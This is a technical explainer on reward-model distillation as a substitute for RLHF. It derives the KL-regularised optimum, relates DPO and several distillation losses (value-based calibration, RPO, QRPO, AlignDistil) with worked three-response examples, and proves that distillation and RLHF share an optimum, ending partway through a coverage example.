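# Reward-Model Distillation as a Substitute for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

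## Background: human comparisons, reward models and the RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model then learns by trial and error to write responses that score well. Reward-model distillation keeps the reward model but replaces the trial and error with a regression, which fits changes in the language model's log-probabilities to differences in score between pairs of responses.

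The modern form of RLHF goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI then applied it to text. They used it for story continuations and summaries in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), and in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

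### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prompt $x$ as the situation and the whole response $y$ as the action. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

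Computing this probability for a finished response takes a single pass through the network. Generating a new response takes one pass per token, in sequence, which is a large part of why reinforcement learning on text takes so much computation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how InstructGPT was built in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote example answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained on the rankings. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those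 of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The supervised fine-tuned model usually also serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fixed model that the trained policy must not differ too much from.

### From comparisons to rewards

People find it hard to put consistent numbers on the quality of a text, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed in early trials, and so RLHF asks them only which response is better. Their answers are noisy all the same. Two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The usual way to get from noisy choices to a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

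$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats this model of human choice as only a convenient approximation, because real labels also reflect fatigue, unclear instructions and disagreement about values.

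The reward model is normally a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Training maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made. If $y_w$ is the response they preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

which is logistic regression on reward differences. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ such pairs, so the InstructGPT contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time, produced up to 36 comparisons per prompt. The resulting scores are a rough guide. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the choices of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned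 from.

Because only differences enter the loss, comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt and set $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),$$

and the two rewards predict the same choices with the same probabilities. No amount of comparison data can tell them apart. Ouyang and colleagues shift their reward model so that the contractors' own answers score zero on average, but that fixes one number for the whole dataset and leaves a free constant for each prompt. The scale of the reward is another matter. Doubling every gap changes the predicted probabilities, so the data do pin the scale down.

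### The RLHF objective and the cost of PPO

Maximising expected reward is a bad goal on its own. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A learned reward makes things worse, since nobody has checked its scores on responses unlike those people compared.

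RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The RLHF objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

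$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward doesn't have to come from people. The same objective covers training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) notes.

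Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise $J$ directly, because a response is a string of discrete choices and the reward has no derivative with respect to them. Reinforcement learning gets around this by sampling. The standard algorithm has been PPO (proximal policy optimization), which works in rounds:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
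2. The training program subtracts $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from each score, which builds the penalty into the reward.
3. A value network, trained alongside the policy, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happened and what the network predicted gives an estimate of the token's advantage.
4. Gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of the others.

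Without a constraint, the last step could change the policy far too much based on a single batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) addresses this by clipping the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, so that moving the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 brings no further gain in the objective.

This training takes a lot of computing resources. The policy has to generate new responses throughout, and Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million in each of their main runs. Training also uses four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, all four were the same size, so training a policy with 6.7 billion parameters required about 27 billion in total. The value network also complicates training. Stiennon and colleagues gave it separate parameters because its early updates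 could otherwise damage the policy. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward models at 6 billion parameters partly because larger ones were unstable in training and made poor starting points for the value network.

### The policy that maximises the objective

PPO searches for the maximum of $J$ step by step, but a short calculation gives the answer in closed form. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

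The sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the prompt and not on the response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression into the objective for a single prompt. The reference policy cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

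The last expectation is a KL divergence, this time from $\pi^*$. Averaging over prompts,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$, the RLHF optimum, is the only maximiser. Zhao and Fan derive the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, but the identity also gives the exact shortfall of every other policy, which is $\beta$ times its average divergence from $\pi^*$. The argument is older than RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and equates it with the one behind variational inference, a standard technique of Bayesian statistics. In that interpretation, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the prior, the reward is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

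The result requires a positive penalty strength $\beta$ and a finite $Z(x)$. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward. The maximum is over all probability distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them.

A toy case shows the formula at work. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
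|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z=2.793$, so the optimum reaches $J=\log Z=1.027$, compared with 0.7 for the reference policy. A policy that always answers C collects the highest reward, but its divergence penalty is so large that its $J$ is only 0.39, lower than the reference policy's. The optimum moves further from the reference policy as $\beta$ gets smaller. Response C has a probability of 0.227 at $\beta=10$, only slightly above its reference probability, and 0.9999 at $\beta=0.1$.

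Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt $x$, and this constant does not affect the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies each weight and the normalizer $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels.

For text, though, such a table would be too large to fill in. The continuations in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes more than $10^{112}$ possible responses for each prompt. They estimated the reward of the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. This worked while the optimal policy stayed near the reference model. Further away it would have taken too many samples, because the estimate then depends on high-reward responses that the reference model almost never produces. Where they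 did have an estimate, PPO fell well short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. So $\pi^*$ is best thought of as the target of reinforcement learning, which practical algorithms approach. Some algorithms optimize a slightly different objective. The objective for the main InstructGPT models, for example, also included a term for predicting ordinary text.

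### The implicit reward and direct preference optimization

The equation that gave the reward in terms of $\pi^*$ can also serve as a definition. For any policy $\pi$, call

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

its implicit reward. It is the reward for which $\pi$ would already be the RLHF optimum, up to a constant for each prompt. The last column of the table holds the implicit rewards of the optimal policy: they are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2, all lowered by $\log Z=1.027$.

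Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that this way of writing rewards loses nothing, provided that the reference policy gives every response some probability. Among all the rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. They were also the first to build a training method for language models on the inversion. For two responses to the same prompt, the term with $Z(x)$ drops out of the difference:

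$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this difference. Putting the right-hand side into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

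This is the loss for training a reward model, with the language model itself as the reward model. Computing each implicit reward requires only the log-probabilities of a finished response under the trained policy and the reference policy. Training requires no value network or sampling, and the partition function does not appear in the loss. On a summarisation task with a 6-billion-parameter model, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge.

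DPO learns only from preference labels, and a label records which response won but not by how much. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, argue that this lets the implicit reward grow towards infinity, and that an explicit reward model is worth keeping. They propose training a reward model first, then using the inversion to fit the policy to that model's scores.

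It is not obvious whether a supervised loss on pairs of responses can reach $\pi^*$, the policy that reinforcement learning aims at. PPO evaluates responses sampled from the current policy throughout training, while a regression learns only from the pairs in its dataset. The closed form specifies the optimal policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a fit to a limited set of pairs will find it.

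## The distillation loss and how it is computed

The RLHF optimum has an explicit formula, so it is possible to test a policy against the formula directly instead of searching for the optimum by trial and error. The test uses the same subtraction as DPO, which removes the unknown $\log Z(x)$. For any two responses to a prompt, the optimum satisfies

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2).$$

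With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the two sides in general no longer agree. The distillation loss is the average squared disagreement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_1)+\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the pair distribution, from which the prompts and response pairs come. The loss is named after knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. DPO replaces $r$ with the policy's implicit rewards, whereas this loss keeps $r$ as a target to match.

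Write $\delta$ for the expression inside the square. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)\big].$$

If the reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is larger under the reward model than under the implicit rewards, $\delta$ is positive and a gradient step makes $y_1$ more likely relative to $y_2$. The gradient shrinks as the two differences approach each other, and it changes direction if the implicit difference becomes the larger one.

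Fisch and colleagues published this loss for offline training in 2024, as did Mao, Li and colleagues, independently, in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*. REBEL, from the same year, applies it to pairs drawn from the model during training. Mao and colleagues objected that many teams using DPO and similar methods ranked sampled responses with a reward model, trained on the ranking, and threw the scores away. If two responses score almost the same and a third scores very differently, the ranking doesn't show this, and training can push the two similar ones apart. Mao and colleagues traced the missing information to the algebra, because substituting the implicit reward for $r$ removes both $Z$ and the reward values, while subtracting removes only $Z$.

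### An example with three responses

The three-response prompt from the background section has reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, its RLHF optimum is about (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). The table compares the reward differences with the implicit-reward differences of three policies.

| Pair | Reward difference | Reference policy | Policy (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | RLHF optimum |
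|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 1 | 0 | 1.609 | 1 |
| C minus B | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 1 |
| C minus A | 2 | 0 | 2.708 | 2 |
| Loss (mean over the pairs) | | 2 | 0.294 | 0 |

Training usually starts from the reference policy, whose implicit rewards are all zero, so the initial loss is the average of 1, 1 and 4. The policy in the fourth column already ranks the three responses correctly but has moved too far from A. The distillation loss pulls it back, which training on the order alone would not do. At the optimum, the difference in implicit rewards equals the reward difference for every pair. For C and A, both are $\log(0.529/0.2)-\log(0.179/0.5)=0.973+1.027=2$.

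### The training procedure

Offline training with this loss has four steps.

1. Train a reward model on human comparisons, with the same logistic loss as in RLHF.
2. Collect prompts, with two or more responses to each.
3. Run the reward model once on every response and store the score. Do the same with the reference policy and store the log-probability.
4. Train the policy. For each batch, compute the policy's log-probabilities of the stored responses, form the loss, and take a gradient step.

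The last step is ordinary supervised learning. Only the policy has to be in memory, because the reward model and the reference policy have already been run and there is no value network. Fisch and colleagues point out that the scoring in step 3 runs fully in parallel and takes much less time than generating text. Step 2 may still require generation, but it happens before training, when the policy isn't changing.

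The responses in step 2 can come from any source. Fisch and colleagues reused the 30,000 preference pairs on which they had trained their reward model, ignoring the labels. Mao and colleagues sampled new responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, 8 per prompt for dialogue and 16 for summarisation, and trained on every possible pair, which gave 28 pairs per dialogue prompt and 120 per summarisation prompt. They also wanted to sample from the policy during training, but lacked the computing power.

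The pairs don't need preference labels. Swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ flips the sign of both differences and leaves the square unchanged, so the loss doesn't depend on which response comes first. Human judgement enters only through the reward model, which can score as many unlabelled pairs as the budget allows. The scores can be any finite numbers and don't have to come from a Bradley–Terry model.

For the same reason, the reward model can be any size. With DPO, the policy is itself the implicit reward model, so a small policy means a small reward model. Distillation uses only stored scores, and Fisch and colleagues note that these can come from a model much larger than the policy. A smaller reward model also works. Mao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on scores from DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller network with a different architecture.

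### Value-based calibration

Mao and colleagues call their version value-based calibration. It differs from the plain distillation loss in one respect that affects the optimum. They divide each reward difference by $\sigma(x)$, the standard deviation of the rewards of the responses sampled for that prompt:

$$\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sigma(x)}-\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

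The policy that makes the distillation loss zero on all pairs is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\gamma\sigma(x))}$. This is the RLHF optimum with the constant $\beta$ replaced by $\gamma\sigma(x)$, so the penalty for deviating from the reference policy is larger on prompts where the scores are widely spread.

Mao and colleagues chose this division because the spread of reward-model scores varies from prompt to prompt, and they wanted stable training. But it can also amplify noise in the reward model. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 0, 1 and 2, and those to another score 0, 0.01 and 0.02. With a constant $\beta$, the policy would barely change on the second prompt, whereas the division gives both prompts identical targets. If a difference of 0.01 is just noise, the policy learns it as strongly as a real preference.

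The targets are also large. In their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.05, so a response one standard deviation better than another should gain 20 in relative log-probability, a factor of about 485 million. They trained for one pass over the data with a learning rate of at most $10^{-6}$, so the policy probably stopped well short of them. If so, the result depends on the length of training as well as on $\gamma$.

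They also changed how the pair losses $\ell_{ij}$ for each prompt are combined, replacing the average with $\lambda\log\sum e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}$, where $\lambda=0.2$. A pair with a loss of 1 then has about 150 times as much influence as a pair that already fits, which keeps the many easy pairs from outweighing the hard ones. A policy that fits every pair still minimises the total. If no available policy can do that, minimising this loss gives a different policy from minimising the average.

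### Other distances

The squared gap is one of several ways to measure the distance between the two differences. NVIDIA proposed reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) in its 2024 technical report on the Nemotron-4 340B models, and *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a general family of losses. RPO minimises a distance $\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b]$, where $a$ is the difference in implicit rewards for a pair and $b$ is the difference in rewards multiplied by a scale $\eta$. If the fit is exact, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\eta r/\beta}$, so the effective penalty strength is $\beta/\eta$.

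One choice of distance is $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$, which gives the distillation loss again. Another turns both differences into preference probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula and compares those:

$$\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b]=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

This is the KL divergence between two weighted coins (Bernoulli distributions). It is zero exactly when $a=b$, so with perfect data and a perfectly flexible policy both distances lead to the same result. Otherwise, they weight errors differently. If the target is 3 and the policy has 0, the squared distance is 4.5 and the Bernoulli distance is 0.50. If the target is 8 and the policy has 5, the squared distance is again 4.5, but the Bernoulli distance is only 0.005, because under the Bradley–Terry model either value means the better response is preferred more than 99% of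 the time. The Bernoulli form therefore gives little weight to pairs whose winner is obvious. Its derivative with respect to $a$, $\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)$, never exceeds 1 in size, so a single extreme reward cannot dominate a batch.

In the squared form, doubling the scale $\eta$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$, apart from a constant factor in the loss, so Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1. In the Bernoulli form, $\eta$ also determines which differences count as obvious, and they tuned it between 1 and 100. DPO is the special case of the Bernoulli form in which the target difference is infinite, and IPO (identity preference optimization) is the special case of the squared form in which the target is the same constant for every pair.

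### More than two responses

With $K$ responses to a prompt there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but the squared loss does not require going through them one by one. Let $e_k=r(x,y_k)-\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_k)$ be the residual of response $k$, and $\bar e$ the average residual for the prompt. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2=K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k-\bar e)^2,$$

which is $K^2$ times the variance of the residuals within the group. In the three-response example the residuals at the reference policy are 0, 1 and 2. Their squared deviations from the mean add up to 2, and three times 2 is 6, the same as $1+1+4$.

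Sun and colleagues use a closely related form. They subtract the average over the other $K-1$ responses from each response's value, then sum the squares. Each residual minus the average of the others equals $\tfrac{K}{K-1}(e_k-\bar e)$, so their loss is also the within-group variance, with a different constant in front.

In the variance form, the average $\bar e$ is the constant that best fits the group's residuals. At the RLHF optimum, every residual equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the variance is zero. Training on pairs is therefore the same as fitting single responses with a free intercept for each prompt, with $\bar e$ serving as the estimate of the unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$.

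The Bernoulli distance also extends to groups. A softmax (which exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials) turns the $K$ scaled rewards into one probability distribution over the group and the $K$ implicit rewards into another. The loss is the KL divergence between them. The constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels again, because adding the same number to all entries leaves a softmax unchanged.

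*DDO-RM* (2026), by Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, also fits a distribution over a finite set of candidate responses, but it aims at a moving target. Let $p_i$ be the current policy's probabilities over the candidates. The target is

$$q_i\propto p_i\,e^{\eta r_i/\tau},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\tau$ a temperature, and the policy learns to match $q$ by minimising the cross-entropy. This resembles the formula for the RLHF optimum, with the current policy where the fixed reference policy would be, and that substitution has large consequences. Start from the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with $\eta/\tau=1$ and the usual rewards. The first target is the familiar (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Once the policy has reached it, the next target gives C a probability of 0.80, and the one after that 0.93. Unless the candidates all score the same, the process has no resting point short of putting everything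 on the best one. The number of updates thus does the job that $\beta$ does in RLHF, and someone has to decide when to stop.

DDO-RM computes its candidate probabilities from the average log-probability per token, so they also differ from the policy's own probabilities. A 100-token response can count as equal to a 10-token response that the model is far more likely to write. To reach the RLHF optimum, DDO-RM would have to use whole-response log-probabilities and keep the reference policy in the target. The DDO-RM paper describes its evidence, from a model with 410 million parameters and two candidates per prompt, as preliminary.

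### Training on single responses

Pairs are necessary only because $Z(x)$ is unknown. If its value were available, the equation for a single response would be enough, and the loss would be

$$\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

$Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference policy, but estimating it by sampling can be impractical. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that for rewards with a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate would take around $10^{40}$ samples. The quantity to average is then $e^{10r}$, and nearly all of its mean comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above average, which no realistic sample contains. An earlier method, DRO, trains a second network to predict the missing term, which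 gives up some of the simplicity of supervised training.

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, QRPO (quantile reward policy optimization), replaces the reward of a response with its rank among responses from the reference policy:

$$r_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

A response that scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's output gets 0.9. If the original rewards vary continuously, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, and the partition function becomes an elementary integral:

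$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this makes $\beta\log Z_q=0.77$. A response at the 77th percentile should keep its reference probability, one at the 90th should become 3.7 times as likely, and one at the median should fall to about 7% of its reference probability. The best possible response should become ten times as likely. In general, the largest possible increase is a factor of about $1/\beta$, while with raw rewards a single very high score can raise a response's probability by a much larger factor.

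QRPO has an exact target, but it is the optimum for the quantile reward, not the original one. In the three-response example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and at $\beta=1$ the best policy is (0.405, 0.328, 0.267), compared with (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) for the raw rewards. The integral for $Z$ assumes that quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. These three discrete values are not, so the integral gives 1.718 instead of the true sum, 2.036. For rewards with only a few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate the sum directly. They also allow further transformations $f$ of the quantile, which change the shape of the optimum, with $Z=\int_0^1 e^{f(t)/\beta}\,dt$.

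They argue for single responses because a target for a pair fixes only the difference between its two responses. Training can match that difference while making both responses less likely, which shifts probability to text outside the dataset. Giving each response its own target prevents this for the responses in the data. The advantage exists only when data are limited. If the data included every possible response, the differences alone would determine each probability, because probabilities must add up to one.

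QRPO needs extra responses from the reference policy for each prompt to estimate the quantiles. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1. They found that one or three were often enough when the training responses came from a stronger model than the one being trained. Such responses tend to score higher than the reference policy's samples, however many there are. As a result, most of them have a quantile near 1 and nearly the same target, so the scores do little to separate good responses from excellent ones.

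### A token-level version

All these losses compare one number per response, although the policy produces a whole distribution over the vocabulary at every token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, use those distributions. Their reward is the implicit reward of a model that DPO has already trained, with $\beta_0$ as its penalty strength. This reward is a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\beta_0\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

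From it they build a teacher, a distribution over the next token for the policy to imitate. Its logits (the raw scores before the softmax) mix those of the two models:

$$z^*_t=\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\,z^{\mathrm{dpo}}_t+\Big(1-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta}\Big)z^{\mathrm{ref}}_t.$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\beta_0$, the teacher lies beyond the DPO model on the line from the reference policy through that model. Training needs no preference pairs and minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher at each position, on either text that the policy generates or existing responses.

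Zhang and colleagues state that the on-policy form of this objective is equivalent to RLHF with the DPO reward. This is true when $\beta=\beta_0$, but not in general. Turning the mixed logits into probabilities introduces a normalising term at each position, which they drop from the proof as a constant. But the term depends on the tokens written so far, which the policy chooses, so it is not constant.

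As a two-token example, suppose the reference policy and the DPO model both give the first tokens $a$ and $b$ a probability of 0.5 each. After $a$, the two models agree on the second token. After $b$, there are two options, to which the reference policy gives 0.5 each and the DPO model gives 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta_0/\beta=2$, the teacher gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each, but the RLHF optimum gives $b$ 0.62 because $b$ can be followed by a high-reward second token. The teacher's probabilities don't reflect that reward because they are computed from the current token alone.

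The method that Zhang and colleagues actually train moves further from the RLHF objective. They add a second DPO model, trained with the preferred and rejected responses swapped, and extrapolate away from it:

$$z^*_t=z^{\mathrm{dpo}}_t+\alpha_t\big(z^{\mathrm{dpo}}_t-z^{\mathrm{rev}}_t\big).$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ grows with the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Its maximum in the main experiments was between 10 and 20. Tokens where the distributions differ widely therefore get a strong push and the others almost none, so the penalty strength effectively varies by token. Mixing logits also requires the models to share the policy's vocabulary, so this approach cannot use a separate reward model that only scores the finished response.

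## The proof that the optimal policies are the same

Under ideal conditions, the distillation loss and reinforcement learning have the same target. In the first theorem of their paper, Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimises the distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective, for any $\beta>0$. They assume four things:

1. The reference policy gives every possible response a positive probability.
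2. The pair distribution $\rho$ gives positive probability to every pair of responses, for every prompt that occurs in the RLHF objective.
3. The reward is deterministic and finite, so each response to a prompt has one fixed score.
4. The minimum is over all possible policies, not only those that some particular network can represent.

### The proof

The RLHF optimum $\pi^*$ matches the reward difference for every pair, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Its loss is therefore zero. A mean of squares cannot be negative, so $\pi^*$ is a minimiser.

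Now let $\pi$ be any other minimiser. Its loss must also be zero. Every pair has positive weight under $\rho$, so a mismatch on a single pair would already make the mean positive. It follows that for all $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y_1)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_1)-\hat r_{\pi^*}(x,y_2).$$

The reference probabilities and $\beta$ appear in the same way on the left and on the right, and they cancel:

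$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Fix one response $y_0$ and use it as $y_2$. Then $\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$ for every $y$, with $c(x)=\pi(y_0\mid x)/\pi^*(y_0\mid x)$. Both policies sum to 1 over $y$, so $c(x)=1$ and the two policies are identical.

The last step works only because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, a constraint that ordinary reward models don't have. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar argument about DPO but stops one step earlier, concluding that the implicit reward equals the true reward plus some $c(x)$. For a normalised policy, $c(x)$ must be $-\beta\log Z(x)$.

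### A response missing from the pairs

The second condition is the hardest to meet in practice. In the three-response example, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=1$, suppose that the data compare only A and B. The loss is then zero whenever

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}=\frac{0.3}{0.5}\,e^{1}=1.631.$$

C does not appear in the loss, so it can have any probability, and A and B share the rest in this ratio. The table shows four such policies and their values of the RLHF objective $J$.

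| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss on A and B | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 0 | 0.274 |
| 0.2 | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.798 |
| 0.529 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0 | 1.027 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.445 |

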